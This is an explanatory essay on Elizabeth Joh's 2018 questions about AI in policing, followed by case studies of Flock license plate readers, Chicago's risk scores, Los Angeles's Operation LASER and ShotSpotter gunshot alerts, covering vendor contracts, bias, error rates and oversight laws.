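# Elizabeth Joh's "Artificial Intelligence and Policing: First Questions" (2018)

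## What the article asks and what it leaves out

*Artificial Intelligence and Policing: First Questions* (2018) is a six-page essay by Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis. It lists questions that communities, lawmakers and police departments should raise before the police use artificial intelligence (AI). Joh studies the rules that govern American police and how new surveillance tools affect those rules.

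The essay grew out of remarks for a symposium on 17 February 2018 titled "Singularity: AI and the Law". The singularity is the hypothetical moment at which machines equal or overtake human beings in general ability. The invitation, Seattle University Law Review's *Law Review Annual Symposium* (2018), listed panels on robots and free speech, accountability for what robots do, and ethics. Joh sat on the accountability panel, where she talked mostly about police robots, according to the transcript, *Panel 2*, by Calo, Chizeck and colleagues. The written essay is about the kind of software that police departments were already using to pick out suspicious people and places, and a reader new to both computing and criminal procedure can follow it.

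### What counts as AI

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input, such as a list of past burglaries, into an output, such as a ranking of street corners. In machine learning, programmers write only part of the procedure. They give the system past records, called training data, and it extracts patterns that it then applies to new cases. Predictive policing means using data to forecast where crime will happen, or who will commit it or be a victim of it, and some of it uses machine learning.

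Joh's definition of AI in policing covers "technologies that apply algorithms to large sets of data", whether they assist human police work or replace it, and does not require them to learn. It therefore includes both machine-learning software that forecasts burglaries and a license plate reader, a camera system that automatically records passing plates with the time and place, even if the reader then only compares each plate with a list of stolen cars.

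*Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice* (2024), a survey of police and court technology, covers a similarly broad range of tools but uses a narrower criterion, sorting them by technique, while Joh sorts them by what they do with data and for whom. The survey classes license plate reading as object recognition, the branch of computer vision that identifies one particular thing rather than a class of things. It counts gunshot detection as AI because the designers use machine learning to teach the system how gunfire differs from other city noise.

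The meaning of "AI" had been changing for years. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who questioned the panelists in Seattle, remarked that people now say "AI" for what they once called statistics, and later analytics and big data. Joh's own usage changed too. In *Policing by Numbers*, the forerunner of the essay, Joh (2014) defined "big data" as the application of artificial intelligence to the vast amount of digitized data now available. Four years later, Joh defined police AI in nearly the same way, as algorithms plus large data sets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Policing: Hints in the Carpenter Decision*, an August draft, Joh (2018) conceded that computer scientists had reason to complain about how non-technical writers use "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm", and said that a somewhat vague definition would have to do.

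A broad use of the term "artificial intelligence" probably works for an introductory checklist. A city council member who wants to know what data the police hold on local drivers has no reason to care whether a neural network is involved. The drawback is that the same questions get equal weight for very different tools. How long the police keep the data is the pressing question about a plate reader, while for a score that rates how dangerous a person is, it is more urgent to ask where the number came from.

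### Why the police are a special case

Joh expects AI to change policing, just as it will change healthcare, insurance, commerce and transportation. But the police, unlike those other fields, may lawfully detain people, arrest them and, in some circumstances, kill them. *Policing by Numbers* offers a contrasting example from retail, in which Target used purchases, such as supplements common in pregnancy, to identify pregnant customers and send them coupons. A customer Target misjudges can throw the coupon away, but if a police system misjudges a driver, an officer may walk up to the car expecting violence.

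For the same reason, Joh does not regard buying AI as ordinary procurement. Police can order uniforms without consulting the public, but Joh wants the public to have a say before a department buys software that helps decide whom officers look at. On the panel, Calo tested a version of this idea by asking why people want a town hall about robots when nobody needs one about new floor mats. Joh's reply was mostly about how robots look and feel to the people who meet them. She had given a better answer earlier, when she said that policing is a public service. For that reason, she thought many stakeholders should help settle who makes the decision when a vendor offers to sell the police an autonomous drone.

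Joh's article doesn't say what falls outside its definition of artificial intelligence. This omission matters a good deal because the definition is so wide. It may even cover the software a police department uses to file its own reports, since that software may also apply algorithms to a large set of data.

Joh has little patience with the symposium's title theme. She dismisses fears of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one, and turns to tools that police can buy. Many informed people agreed with her in 2018. Calo, in *Keynote Address*, told the same audience that in many fields matching human performance seemed "a distant dream", and cited as evidence some AI-written erotica that he described as terrible. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day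 or more. Little in the essay depends on the dismissal, because all of its questions are worth asking even if no machine is superintelligent.

### The questions themselves

In Part I, Joh first asks what AI the police have and whom they must tell about it. She then turns to the contract with the vendor, because a private agreement can settle who controls the data, who may examine the algorithm, and what happens after a data breach, all of which most people would expect a law to settle. Intrado's Beware software, for example, gave police a threat "score" for a person. As Joh noted in the August draft, Intrado protected the method behind the score as a trade secret. An officer could act on the score, but neither the officer nor the person it described had any obvious way to check it.

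Part II is about how bias gets into a system and who may test for it. One way it gets in is through a training set that leaves people out. Howard Chizeck, an engineer on the Seattle panel, recalled a camera company whose photo recognition failed on people with dark skin because the company had trained it on too few of them. In that case, at least, the remedy is clearly a better sample.

Police records pose a harder problem, since they show what the police did as well as what offenders did. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but officers spend twice as long in one of them. They will make roughly twice as many arrests there. A system that learns from those arrests will rate that district as riskier and recommend more patrols. The extra patrols will lead to more arrests, which will seem to confirm the forecast. More data of the same sort strengthens this feedback loop.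 To detect it, a tester needs to see the system's inputs and outputs, so the answer to Joh's question about who may test for bias depends on what access the vendor's contract allows.

In Part III Joh asks what it means for a system to "work", what should follow from its errors, and which uses should be off limits. Engineers alone can't settle what "work" means, because people may judge the same results differently. When South Wales Police tried out face recognition at the Champions League final in June 2017, the system produced 2,470 alerts for possible matches, and 92% of them were wrong, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Crime and Criminal Justice*. That leaves about 200 correct alerts. A commander might call this a success, provided that officers checked each alert carefully before approaching anyone, but the people wrongly flagged in the other 2,270 or so alerts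 might disagree.

Claims about crime rates are no easier to judge. In *Policing by Numbers*, Joh mentions that police in Santa Cruz, California, reported a dramatic fall in burglaries after they began to rely on computer forecasts. But burglaries might have fallen anyway, and checking this would require a comparison with similar places that didn't use the forecasts.

Someone also has to be responsible for errors. If a false alert leads to a wrongful stop, the officer can blame the software, the department can blame the vendor, and the vendor can point to a contract that describes the tool as only advisory. Joh does not say who should be held responsible, but raising the question before a department buys the software is useful because the department can still write the answer into the contract.

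Some uses are easy to rule out. An Israeli company, Faception, has advertised software that classifies strangers as terrorists or pedophiles from their faces, and a police force could refuse it simply because nobody should believe its classifications. On the panel, Joh gave the harder case of police vehicles that correctly ticket every driver who speeds. "Do we want to live in a world of perfect, total enforcement?" she asked, and answered that of course we do not. Making the system more accurate would not address her objection, because it would bring that world closer. The last group of questions is therefore separate from the group about bias, since a community could be satisfied that a tool treats everyone alike and still not want it.

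### What is missing

Joh does not rank the questions, propose rules, or analyze the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

The constitutional gap is the least troubling, since Joh had filled much of it elsewhere. *Policing by Numbers* argues that predictive policing, mass surveillance systems and the potential use of DNA databanks suggest a need for new Fourth Amendment lines. A 2016 article introduced two terms that recur in Joh's later work: "surveillance discretion", the freedom of the police to decide whom to watch or investigate, and "automated suspicion", in which software rather than an officer picks out people or conduct as suspicious. Under existing law, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific factual grounds, to stop someone briefly without a warrant, and it is unclear how far a machine's output can supply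 those grounds. Someone who reads only this six-page essay will not learn that the debate exists. A sentence pointing to it would have helped, though a full treatment would have made the essay unsuitable for beginners.

Whether Joh should have offered rules is more debatable. In his keynote, Calo, who had spent about ten years in conversations about robots and the law, said that asking questions had been enough for a long time. But courts and companies were now using these systems on real people, he said, and scholars should start to supply answers.

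Joh made a point on the panel that partly justifies offering questions instead of a rule. She observed that American policing is local and that the country has no way to impose the top-down control that might be possible in Japan. Nobody could have imposed a law professor's single rule nationwide, but any town can use a list of questions. Someone in the town still has to be able to answer them, though, and Joh notes in her August draft that about half of American law enforcement agencies employ fewer than ten full-time officers. An agency that small is unlikely to have anyone who can audit an algorithm or argue with a vendor's lawyers over data ownership. It would find a model contract more useful than questions about what a contract should cover.

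The Policing Project's *Our Framework*, a later work from a center at New York University's law school, illustrates the alternative by offering draft rules with definitions. It says an agency "uses" an AI system whenever it operates the system or draws on data from it, no matter who owns either, so an agency can't excuse itself by saying the tool belongs to someone else. *Our Framework* also states that AI tools differ widely in how much they may affect individual rights, and it lists face recognition and predictive policing among those that raise serious concerns.

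The essay's biggest omission is a ranking of its questions. They have a natural order, although Joh does not spell it out, because nobody can test a system for bias without knowing that the police have it, or if the contract forbids the test. A council with only one evening for the subject would do best to use it on Part I. Joh leaves the council to work this out for itself, when a short paragraph could have explained it.

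### Who has used the essay

Few works have drawn directly on the essay, and the clearest example is Joh's own. Her August 2018 draft on *Carpenter v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about cellphone location records, repeats the essay's definition of AI in policing and credits it in a footnote, but doesn't take up the essay's questions. Scholars who cite Joh on police technology have instead cited her 2014 article for its account of predictive policing in New Jersey, a later article on smart cities, and another on "reckless automation".

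The essay may have found a more practical audience among judges. The Washington State courts' website hosts a copy among materials from 2019, and the most likely occasion is the state Supreme Court's half-day symposium on 10 May that year. According to ACLU-WA's announcement, *Supreme Court Symposium* (2019), the meeting would cover AI in public decision-making, including policing and the justice system, and whether such systems could ever be transparent and accountable enough to deserve public confidence. The essay would have suited that discussion well because it is six pages of plain questions.

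Joh's essay *Automated Policing* (2018) is also a numbered list. Its first question is how to respond to deskilling, the loss of skills among workers whose tasks a machine has taken over. She took up that question in a separate piece, *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019). Her emphasis had shifted by *Ethical AI in American Policing* (2022), in which she argued that broad principles for responsible AI are of limited value to the police and looked for ethical guidance that takes account of the history of American policing in particular.

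Other writers have asked similar questions, though not necessarily because they had read Joh. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024) is about how to design for community stakeholders' encounters with police AI. In *Machine Learning and the Police*, Vestby and Vestby (2019) offer a "toolbox" of questions about the parts of a machine-learning model. They also argue that people with no training in machine learning can and should review such models, which Joh takes for granted. Their reason is that many of the important issues come to light without detailed knowledge of the learning algorithm. If they are right, the small-town council is better able to review a model than it seems, at least once the vendor has agreed to give it access.

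## License plate readers: private vendors and public accountability

License plate readers are Joh's first example of AI in policing, and they suit her questions about vendors well because a private company usually supplies the cameras, the database and the contract. Enough cities have now bought, debated and in some cases cancelled these systems that a council can learn from them what answers to expect to Joh's questions.

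### From a photograph to a national search

A roadside camera photographs each passing vehicle, usually from behind. Software converts the plate's characters to text and records details such as the vehicle's make, model and color. The system adds the time and place and uploads the record to a database.

The system immediately compares the plate with "hotlists" of vehicles that police are looking for. Many agencies allow checks against FBI lists of stolen vehicles and missing persons. One widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The EFF is a digital rights group that wants cities to shut these networks down.

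A license plate reader's record stays in the database whether or not it matched anything. In Monroe, Washington, the order form from the vendor, Flock Safety, sets the retention period at 30 days. During that time, an officer can look up where a car has been, even without a plate number. Police in Tempe, Arizona, appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain time.

Officers can also search the cameras of other agencies that have agreed to share. Ridgeland, Mississippi, has more than 50 cameras, about one for every 500 residents, but EFF found that its police could search more than 20,000. A former Ridgeland chief compared the technology to an officer standing by the road with a pen and a notepad. The comparison is fair for one camera, but it leaves out the network, which lets police search records from thousands of cameras in other towns within seconds.

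### Who approved it, and who owns the data?

Thousands of police agencies use Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. Elected officials often vote on the purchase. The City of Everett's *Flock Safety Order Form A-1.A* (2025), from Washington State, records council approval in April 2025 and a total price of $500,000. But officials who vote may not have a choice of supplier. Fort Bend County's *Agreement for Flock Safety Platform* (2024), from Texas, incorporates a "Sole Source Letter", a type of document agencies use to justify buying without competitive bids.

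Joh asks who controls the data. Under the City of Everett contract, Flock does not own the city's data and may not sell it. But Flock may anonymize the data and use the anonymized version forever, including to train machine learning systems.

Flock then changed its standard terms. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compared the February 2026 version with earlier ones and found that Flock had removed its promise not to sell customer data. Flock had also gained a perpetual right to use the data to "support and improve" its services, and the exclusive right to decide how and when customers could see data that they formally owned. The company replied in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) that customers still owned and controlled their data.

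In August Flock partly reversed course. In *Building on Trust*, its chief legal officer, Dan Haley (2026), announced that the terms now prohibited sales, which he said had never happened, and treated unauthorized sharing as a breach of contract. He mentioned no change to the perpetual license. The new terms apply only to customers whose agreements refer to the terms on Flock's website, so neighboring towns with identical cameras may have different rights. A council member who wants to know who owns the data has to find out which kind of contract the town signed and then recheck the website every few months.

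### Who searches, and why?

More than 80 Massachusetts police departments have contracts with Flock, and records show that departments in the state share drivers' locations with a network of over 7,000 agencies and organizations, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Flock gives law enforcement all over the country access to your location* (2025). When officers search the network, the software prompts them to enter a reason.

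Those reasons are the best evidence of what the police do with the system. EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including at least 38 by Tulsa police. Police in Lubbock, Texas, gave "protest veh" as the reason for two searches that reached 5,966 camera networks. Some searches were meant to protect demonstrators, such as 22 by an officer in Wichita, Kansas, who was following up a tip about someone causing harm at protests.

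Flock Safety's reply, *Is Flock Mass Surveillance?* (2026), calls the misuse isolated and puts it at 0.48% of agencies. That figure is too low because it counts only the 19 agencies whose searches matched the "No Kings" rallies of June and October 2025. Counting all of the 50 or more agencies would give at least 1.3%. Still, 1.3% is small, and a few hundred searches out of 12 million is a tiny share. Flock is also right that the word "protest" in a log doesn't prove that the police were looking for a peaceful marcher.

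I don't think we can conclude much from either percentage, because both count only the officers who wrote down what they were doing. In about a fifth of the searches, some 2.4 million, officers gave a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query". An officer who uses the system to stalk an ex-wife is unlikely to record that as the reason. Flock has said it will make officers select a specific crime, but an officer can select a false one.

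A later analysis of the logs is in some ways more revealing because it covers searches that agencies were willing to defend. EFF reported in May 2026 that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in 15 months to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of their searches, and a school spokesperson defended them. Officers at 26 agencies used the network for noise complaints. Flock Safety (2026) limits use to crime and "bona fide investigations" in a police contract from July 2026, a phrase broad enough to cover many of these searches.

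### After misuse or a breach

In San Diego, several council members turned against the license plate cameras around the time reports emerged that an officer may have used them to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The council voted unanimously on 16 November 2026 to end the contract. Oklahoma City's police disclosed two cases of officer misuse, but its council renewed its Flock contract by five votes to three, as Frank (2026) reported in *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*. The council also imposed new oversight on the company for the first time, according to Smothers (2026) in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*.

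Flock's August terms ban stalking and harassment, and let the company suspend a user on reasonable suspicion of a violation. That is an improvement, though it relies on a vendor to police its own paying customers. Stanley warned that the February terms could shift the cost of a data breach from Flock to taxpayers. The August terms add security commitments, which Haley describes as additional contractual protections.

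### When the software chooses the car

With a hotlist, a person has already decided that a particular car matters. Flock has begun to sell tools that pick out suspicious cars for the police. In February 2025 it announced "Multi-State Insights", which alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in several states. Another tool, "Convoy Search", looks for vehicles that travel together. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, calls such features "suspicion-generation", which is close to what Joh called automated suspicion nine years earlier.

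The phrase "suspect vehicles" could mean only cars the police have already listed. But in marketing that Stanley quotes, Flock also urges departments to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states", which is hard to read as limited to those cars.

Innocent drivers also cross state lines routinely. Suppose a million vehicles pass a region's cameras and 100 of them belong to traffickers. Software that flagged 90% of the traffickers and 1% of everyone else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 wrong ones. These numbers are invented, and the real tool may do much better or worse. A council would need the real numbers to answer Joh's question about whether the system works.

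### How a seller comes to set policy

Joh (2017) argued in *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* that companies' commercial interests can override the openness normally required of the police. The most extreme example is the stingray, a device that imitates a cellphone tower so that nearby phones identify themselves. Police departments had to sign nondisclosure agreements to get one from the Harris Corporation. Baltimore's agreement required its police to seek dismissal of a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal anything about the device. A detective there testified that the department had used stingrays 4,300 times since 2007. When another Baltimore detective cited the agreement in court, the judge replied that the detective had no such agreement with the court.

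Flock's network is much less secret, since ordinary records requests produced millions of log entries. Joh's point about design fits it better. When police in Charlotte, North Carolina, shot Keith Scott in 2016, an officer's body camera had saved the 30 seconds before he switched it on, but its design left out the sound, without anyone in Charlotte having to choose that. Similarly, if a search box accepts a single word, that becomes the policy of any department without a stricter rule.

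Vendors also use trial offers to win long-term police customers. In April 2017 Taser, which was renaming itself Axon, offered every American police department free body cameras and data storage for a year. Storage was the profitable part. Joh gives the example of Birmingham, Alabama, where the cameras cost about $180,000 and the five-year contract $889,000. Flock has also used trials, including one with the US Border Patrol in the first half of 2025. Switching vendors can be difficult. When New York's police dropped the data company Palantir in 2017, Palantir handed over its analysis without the key needed to translate it for a new system.

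Joh and Joo (2022), in *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies*, extended the argument from single products to platforms. Police need somewhere to manage all their data, and vendors are competing to own the dominant platform for it. Reno, Nevada, for example, replaced its Flock cameras in October 2026 with plate readers included in an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon, as Heath (2026) reported in *Flock is out in Reno*. The switch satisfied residents who objected to Flock in particular, but left those who objected to plate readers with a longer commitment to a bigger supplier.

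Catherine Crump argued in *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) that federal grants can leave local officials out of decisions about surveillance, because equipment that costs a city nothing may never come up for debate. Companies have also refused to show defense experts their source code, as the maker of the DNA software TrueAllele did, and some courts have accepted this. Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should recognize no special privilege for trade secrets, since a judge can order the defense to keep the code confidential. I find this persuasive because a company that sells evidence to the state can reasonably expect courts to keep its code from competitors, but not from a defendant whom the evidence may send to prison.

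Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *Visible Policing* (2021) describes lawsuits over public records as a "shadow docket" of criminal procedure, in which courts shape oversight of police technology without ruling on whether a search was lawful. Much of what the public knows about Flock comes from records requests, so oversight depends on a few persistent journalists and advocacy groups, and on Flock continuing to log the information they need.

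### What the cameras are good for

According to Siatkowski's *Surveillance or safety?* (2026), Oklahoma City signed with Flock in 2023 to solve crimes more quickly. Speed is the best argument for license plate reader networks. If someone is kidnapped at noon, police want to know by one o'clock where the car went, and they cannot go back and photograph it.

One disputed search shows both the value of speed and the weakness of the logs. An officer in Johnson County, Texas, logged the reason for the search as "had an abortion, search for female". EFF presented this as surveillance of reproductive health care. Flock Safety points out that the sheriff said the woman was missing and possibly in danger from domestic violence. If so, a delay could have been deadly, but nobody could have learned that from the log.

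EFF responds that police can ask a judge for a warrant, as they do for other location data. Getting a warrant takes time, but a rule with an exception for emergencies would keep most of the benefit in a kidnapping and still prevent the search over loud music. Whether the Constitution already requires a warrant is a separate question for the courts.

There is little evidence on how license plate readers affect crime. Lum, Hibdon and colleagues (2011), in *License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, randomly assigned patrols with readers to high-crime spots in two neighboring jurisdictions and found no deterrent effect. But they tested only a small number of patrols, so their study is little help in judging whether a large fixed network helps detectives after a crime. San Diego could now provide a better test, if someone compares how many car thefts and robberies its police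 solve before and after the cameras are shut off.

### Do approval laws work?

In 2013, Seattle passed the first local law requiring prior approval for surveillance equipment purchases, after its police acquired a drone without telling the council. Santa Clara County, California, followed in 2016 and also required annual reports on how the police used each tool, including whether it recorded people not suspected of anything. Oakland created a privacy commission the same year. By 2020, fourteen local governments had formal controls, and the ACLU, which offers a model bill, later counted more than twenty.

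San Diego's approval law guaranteed a public decision on plate readers, but the council turned against them only after a scandal. A decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, and public opposition ended the program, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the refugee advocacy group shared. The city adopted the approval law in 2022. A year later the council approved plate readers against the advice of its own privacy board. It voted to remove them in 2026 amid growing concern about privacy and police abuse, as Hindmon and Rusch (2026) reported in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

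Cities can also refuse contracts without such a law. By Stanley's count, nearly 50 declined to approve or fund Flock contracts in about a year, probably more than the number of places that have approval laws. An ordinary budget vote was enough for them. This is why it mattered that Flock's February terms made it harder to leave a contract when a council withheld the money, and that the August terms dropped language restricting such decisions.

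By 2021, Joh wanted more than local control, and in a *Science* article she called for state and national legislation, according to UC Davis' *Facial Recognition, Cameras, Other Tools Police Use Raise Questions About Accountability*. Since 2016, California law has barred police from sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies, as the ACLU of Northern California's *Get the Flock Out* explains, but enforcement has been weak. In the small town of Tiburon, a newspaper audited six months of searches and found 16,029 potentially illegal ones by 41 California agencies, Local News Matters reported. The police department's own audit of the same six months disclosed 18 fewer agencies than the newspaper found, and the keywords it used would have missed nearly 97% of the searches.

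## Risk lists and gunshot sensors in Chicago and Los Angeles

Unlike plate readers, which record every passing driver, some police systems single out particular people and places as dangerous. That makes them a better test of Joh's questions about bias, errors and whether a system "works". Joh's *Police Technology Experiments* (2025) examines three of them: a list that ranked Chicagoans by their risk of being involved in a shooting, a points system for repeat offenders in Los Angeles, and microphones that listen for gunfire in Chicago. Inspectors general, who audit city agencies, investigated all three, so the public knows far more about them than about most police software.

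### Which crimes feed the loop

Joh had argued in *Feeding the Machine* (2017) that police both buy crime-forecasting software and produce the data it uses. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the resulting feedback loop in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), using the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that marks small squares on a map as likely crime scenes. They ran the algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and compared its forecasts with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. The survey suggested that Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have directed police at Black residents about twice as often as at white residents. When Lum and Isaac added the crimes that extra patrols would find, the algorithm predicted even more crime in the same places.

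This was a simulation, and the loop should be strongest for drug crime, which police mostly find by looking for it. Burglary is different because victims usually report it. PredPol's real trial in Los Angeles covered burglary and car theft, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Police made more arrests in the places the software flagged, apparently because more crime happened there, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in the share of minorities among those arrested. PredPol's founders were among the researchers, so the finding calls for some caution. But the two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a council worried about bias should first ask which crimes are in the software's data.

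### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 Chicago police began scoring people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, called the Strategic Subject List. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), its fifth version had eight inputs, including age at latest arrest, arrests for drugs and weapons, gang affiliation, and the number of times the person had been shot. Scores ran up to 500, and younger people tended to score higher.

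Chicago's model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, even if only for speeding, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. The model treated having been shot as a sign of danger, but it didn't score victims who had never been arrested, because the police had no identification number for them.

Police might visit someone at home because of a high score. On these visits, called "custom notifications", officers delivered a letter that described what they knew of the person's record and warned of the consequences of further violence. They were also meant to offer help, but Joh cites records showing that only 26 of the 1,024 visits attempted in 2016 led to a meeting where social services were on offer. Someone who had received a notification might also face harsher charges if later arrested.

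The harsher charges are hard to defend because the score did not separate likely victims from likely shooters. A man might rank high partly because he had been shot twice, which is a much better reason to offer him help than to charge him more severely.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, evaluated the 2013 pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. They concluded that the pilot "does not appear to have been successful in reducing gun violence". Police contested this, according to Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and civil rights. The researchers also found that the pilot may have helped police clear shootings, which usually means arresting a suspect, but they could not establish why. Detectives may have used the list to find the right suspects sooner. They may also have arrested people because they were on the list, and the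 number of arrests alone can't distinguish the two.

By the time RAND published, the police were already using version five. Neither the police nor RAND ever evaluated versions two to five. If a department replaces its software faster than anyone can test it, the department can always reply that a bad result applies to an old version.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the police department's risk scores had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019. People who stayed out of trouble during that time kept their old scores, and people first arrested in 2017 had none. A small share of the records contained obvious errors, such as crimes dated after the offender's death. Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified only 16.3%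 as confirmed members.

The model also counted arrests whether or not a conviction followed. The Inspector General warned that this might have "effectively punished individuals for criminal acts for which they had not been convicted", but took no position on whether arrests alone predict violence. Counting such arrests in a forecast can make sense, since a case can collapse because a witness is afraid to testify, and the man released may still be in danger. Police who want to use that information to protect someone should still keep it away from charging decisions, but Chicago's police let every sworn officer see the scores and mentioned them in arrest reports.

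The department shut the program down in November 2019. It had still not received the model itself from the university, so it could not have run the program alone.

### Operation LASER's points

Los Angeles police ran Operation LASER from 2011 to 2019. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumors. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after talking to people on the street, and picked out names to investigate. Each person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, any past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Each police area was told to list the 12 people with the most points as "Chronic Offenders".

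A man on parole with a past handgun arrest would have 10 points, and two police contacts would bring him to 12. If officers stopped him three more times, he would have 15, even if he had done nothing wrong since. Because the list was a ranking, those three stops would move him above a gang member on probation with four contacts, who would have 14 points.

Accounts differ on whether ordinary stops added to a person's points. Police staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General that a contact added a point only if the officer's card showed that a gun was involved, but no program document said so. Officers described a looser rule to Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who spent two and a half years studying the department. One told her that because every contact added a point, there was reason to fill out a card on someone daily instead of waiting two weeks. Stops for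 jaywalking could count. Brayne concluded that these contacts were "both causes and consequences of high point values", a phrase Joh quotes.

Based on the Inspector General's figures, this loop appears to have mattered a lot for a few people and little for most. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five contacts, worth less than a single handgun arrest, but several had between 20 and 45. Under rules introduced in 2017, which gave five points for each recent violent-crime arrest, 45 contacts were worth as much as nine such arrests.

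The points often had no effect on who was listed. Of the eight police areas that the Inspector General's staff visited, five took names informally from officers and two did not use the points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had one violent-crime arrest or none. Joh argues that LASER let officers slip their own discretion into a supposedly objective calculation. She is right, but officers in many places had little need to do so because nobody required them to do the calculation.

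About 53% of active Chronic Offenders were Hispanic, 31% Black and 15% white, close to the shares among people arrested for serious violent crimes. This is some evidence that the list didn't add a large racial bias of its own. The arrests themselves could still be biased, although police have less discretion over whom to arrest for murder than over whom to stop for jaywalking.

Being on the list seems to have affected most people less than the surgical language implied. When officers tried to check on or contact someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The Inspector General called the direct impact on most people "somewhat limited", but noted that about half the database entries did not show whether LASER had prompted the police activity.

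The department's paid research partner credited LASER with cutting homicides in Newton, the pilot area, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but homicide counts in a single police area can vary widely from year to year. LASER also sent patrols to high-crime zones, where violent crime fell 5% from 2017 to 2018, only slightly more than the 4% fall outside them. The record of how long police spent in the zones was unreliable, because three zones included police buildings and cars parked there counted as patrols.

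In The Daily Texan's *use of big data can transform police practices* (2017), Brayne recommended treating predictions with caution, but she did not conclude that police should stop using data. She said the best cases were divisions whose leaders introduced the data carefully. LASER left so much up to each area that having careful leaders was a matter of luck.

### What 50,176 gunshot alerts can show

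ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and streetlights. When they pick up a bang, software estimates where it came from using the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. If the noise resembles gunfire, a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 that covered 12 police districts. According to a study Joh cites by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, these districts had the highest proportions of Black and Hispanic residents.

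Chicago police responded to 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases (9.1%). The Inspector General could match only 1,056 alerts (2.1%) to a report of an investigatory stop.

Both percentages are probably too low. The first includes 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises it to 10.9%. The second omits stops that officers filed under a different event number. In a sample of 72 unmatched stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter, 13 described stops made in response to a specific alert. Even allowing for both problems, officers usually arrived and found nothing they could document.

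That does not mean that nine in ten alerts were false. SoundThinking, which changed its name from ShotSpotter in 2023, points out in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that a shooter may pick up the shell casings and witnesses may leave before the police arrive. The company regards the alert and its recording as evidence of gunfire themselves, and puts its false-positive rate at 0.5%.

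The company's objection is sound, but its own figure has the same problem. An officer who arrives at an empty street can't tell whether someone fired a gun and left or just set off a firework, so false alerts can easily go unreported. A better test would be to set off fireworks and fire blanks at times only the testers know, and count how often the company's reviewers confuse the two.

ShotSpotter's supporters and critics have different results in mind, so even perfect detection would not settle whether it works. Joh suggests that Chicago's unstated hypothesis was that faster responses would reduce gun violence. The outside research that the Inspector General cites offers little support for this. A study in St. Louis found an 80% rise in police responses to reported gunfire and no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties found no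 significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, although county totals might not show a local effect from sensors that cover a few neighborhoods.

SoundThinking says critics overlook ShotSpotter's greatest use, which is saving lives. By the company's analysis, the system alerted Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom nobody had reported to 911. If that is right, it is the strongest argument for the system, since a wounded person can bleed to death before a neighbor decides to call. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the 800 survived because help came sooner. Hospital records could help answer that, which would be more useful to a city council than another count of shell casings.

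The sensors also affected stops and searches in a way that no accuracy test would detect. In 10 of the 72 sampled reports, officers who were not responding to a particular alert cited the frequency of alerts in the neighborhood to justify stopping or searching someone. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and gave them the finger. They noticed a heavy object in his pocket, cited the many alerts nearby, patted him down and found no weapon. Police can't use this justification in districts without sensors, however much gunfire there is.

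Joh criticizes Chicago for renewing the contract in August 2021 despite the Inspector General's findings. The city had exercised its option to extend in December 2020, before the findings came out. Its later decisions are harder to excuse. Mayor Brandon Johnson's administration extended the contract again in 2023, after Johnson had promised not to, and the system ran until September 2024. By then the city had spent more than $53 million on it.

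### Treating police technology as an experiment

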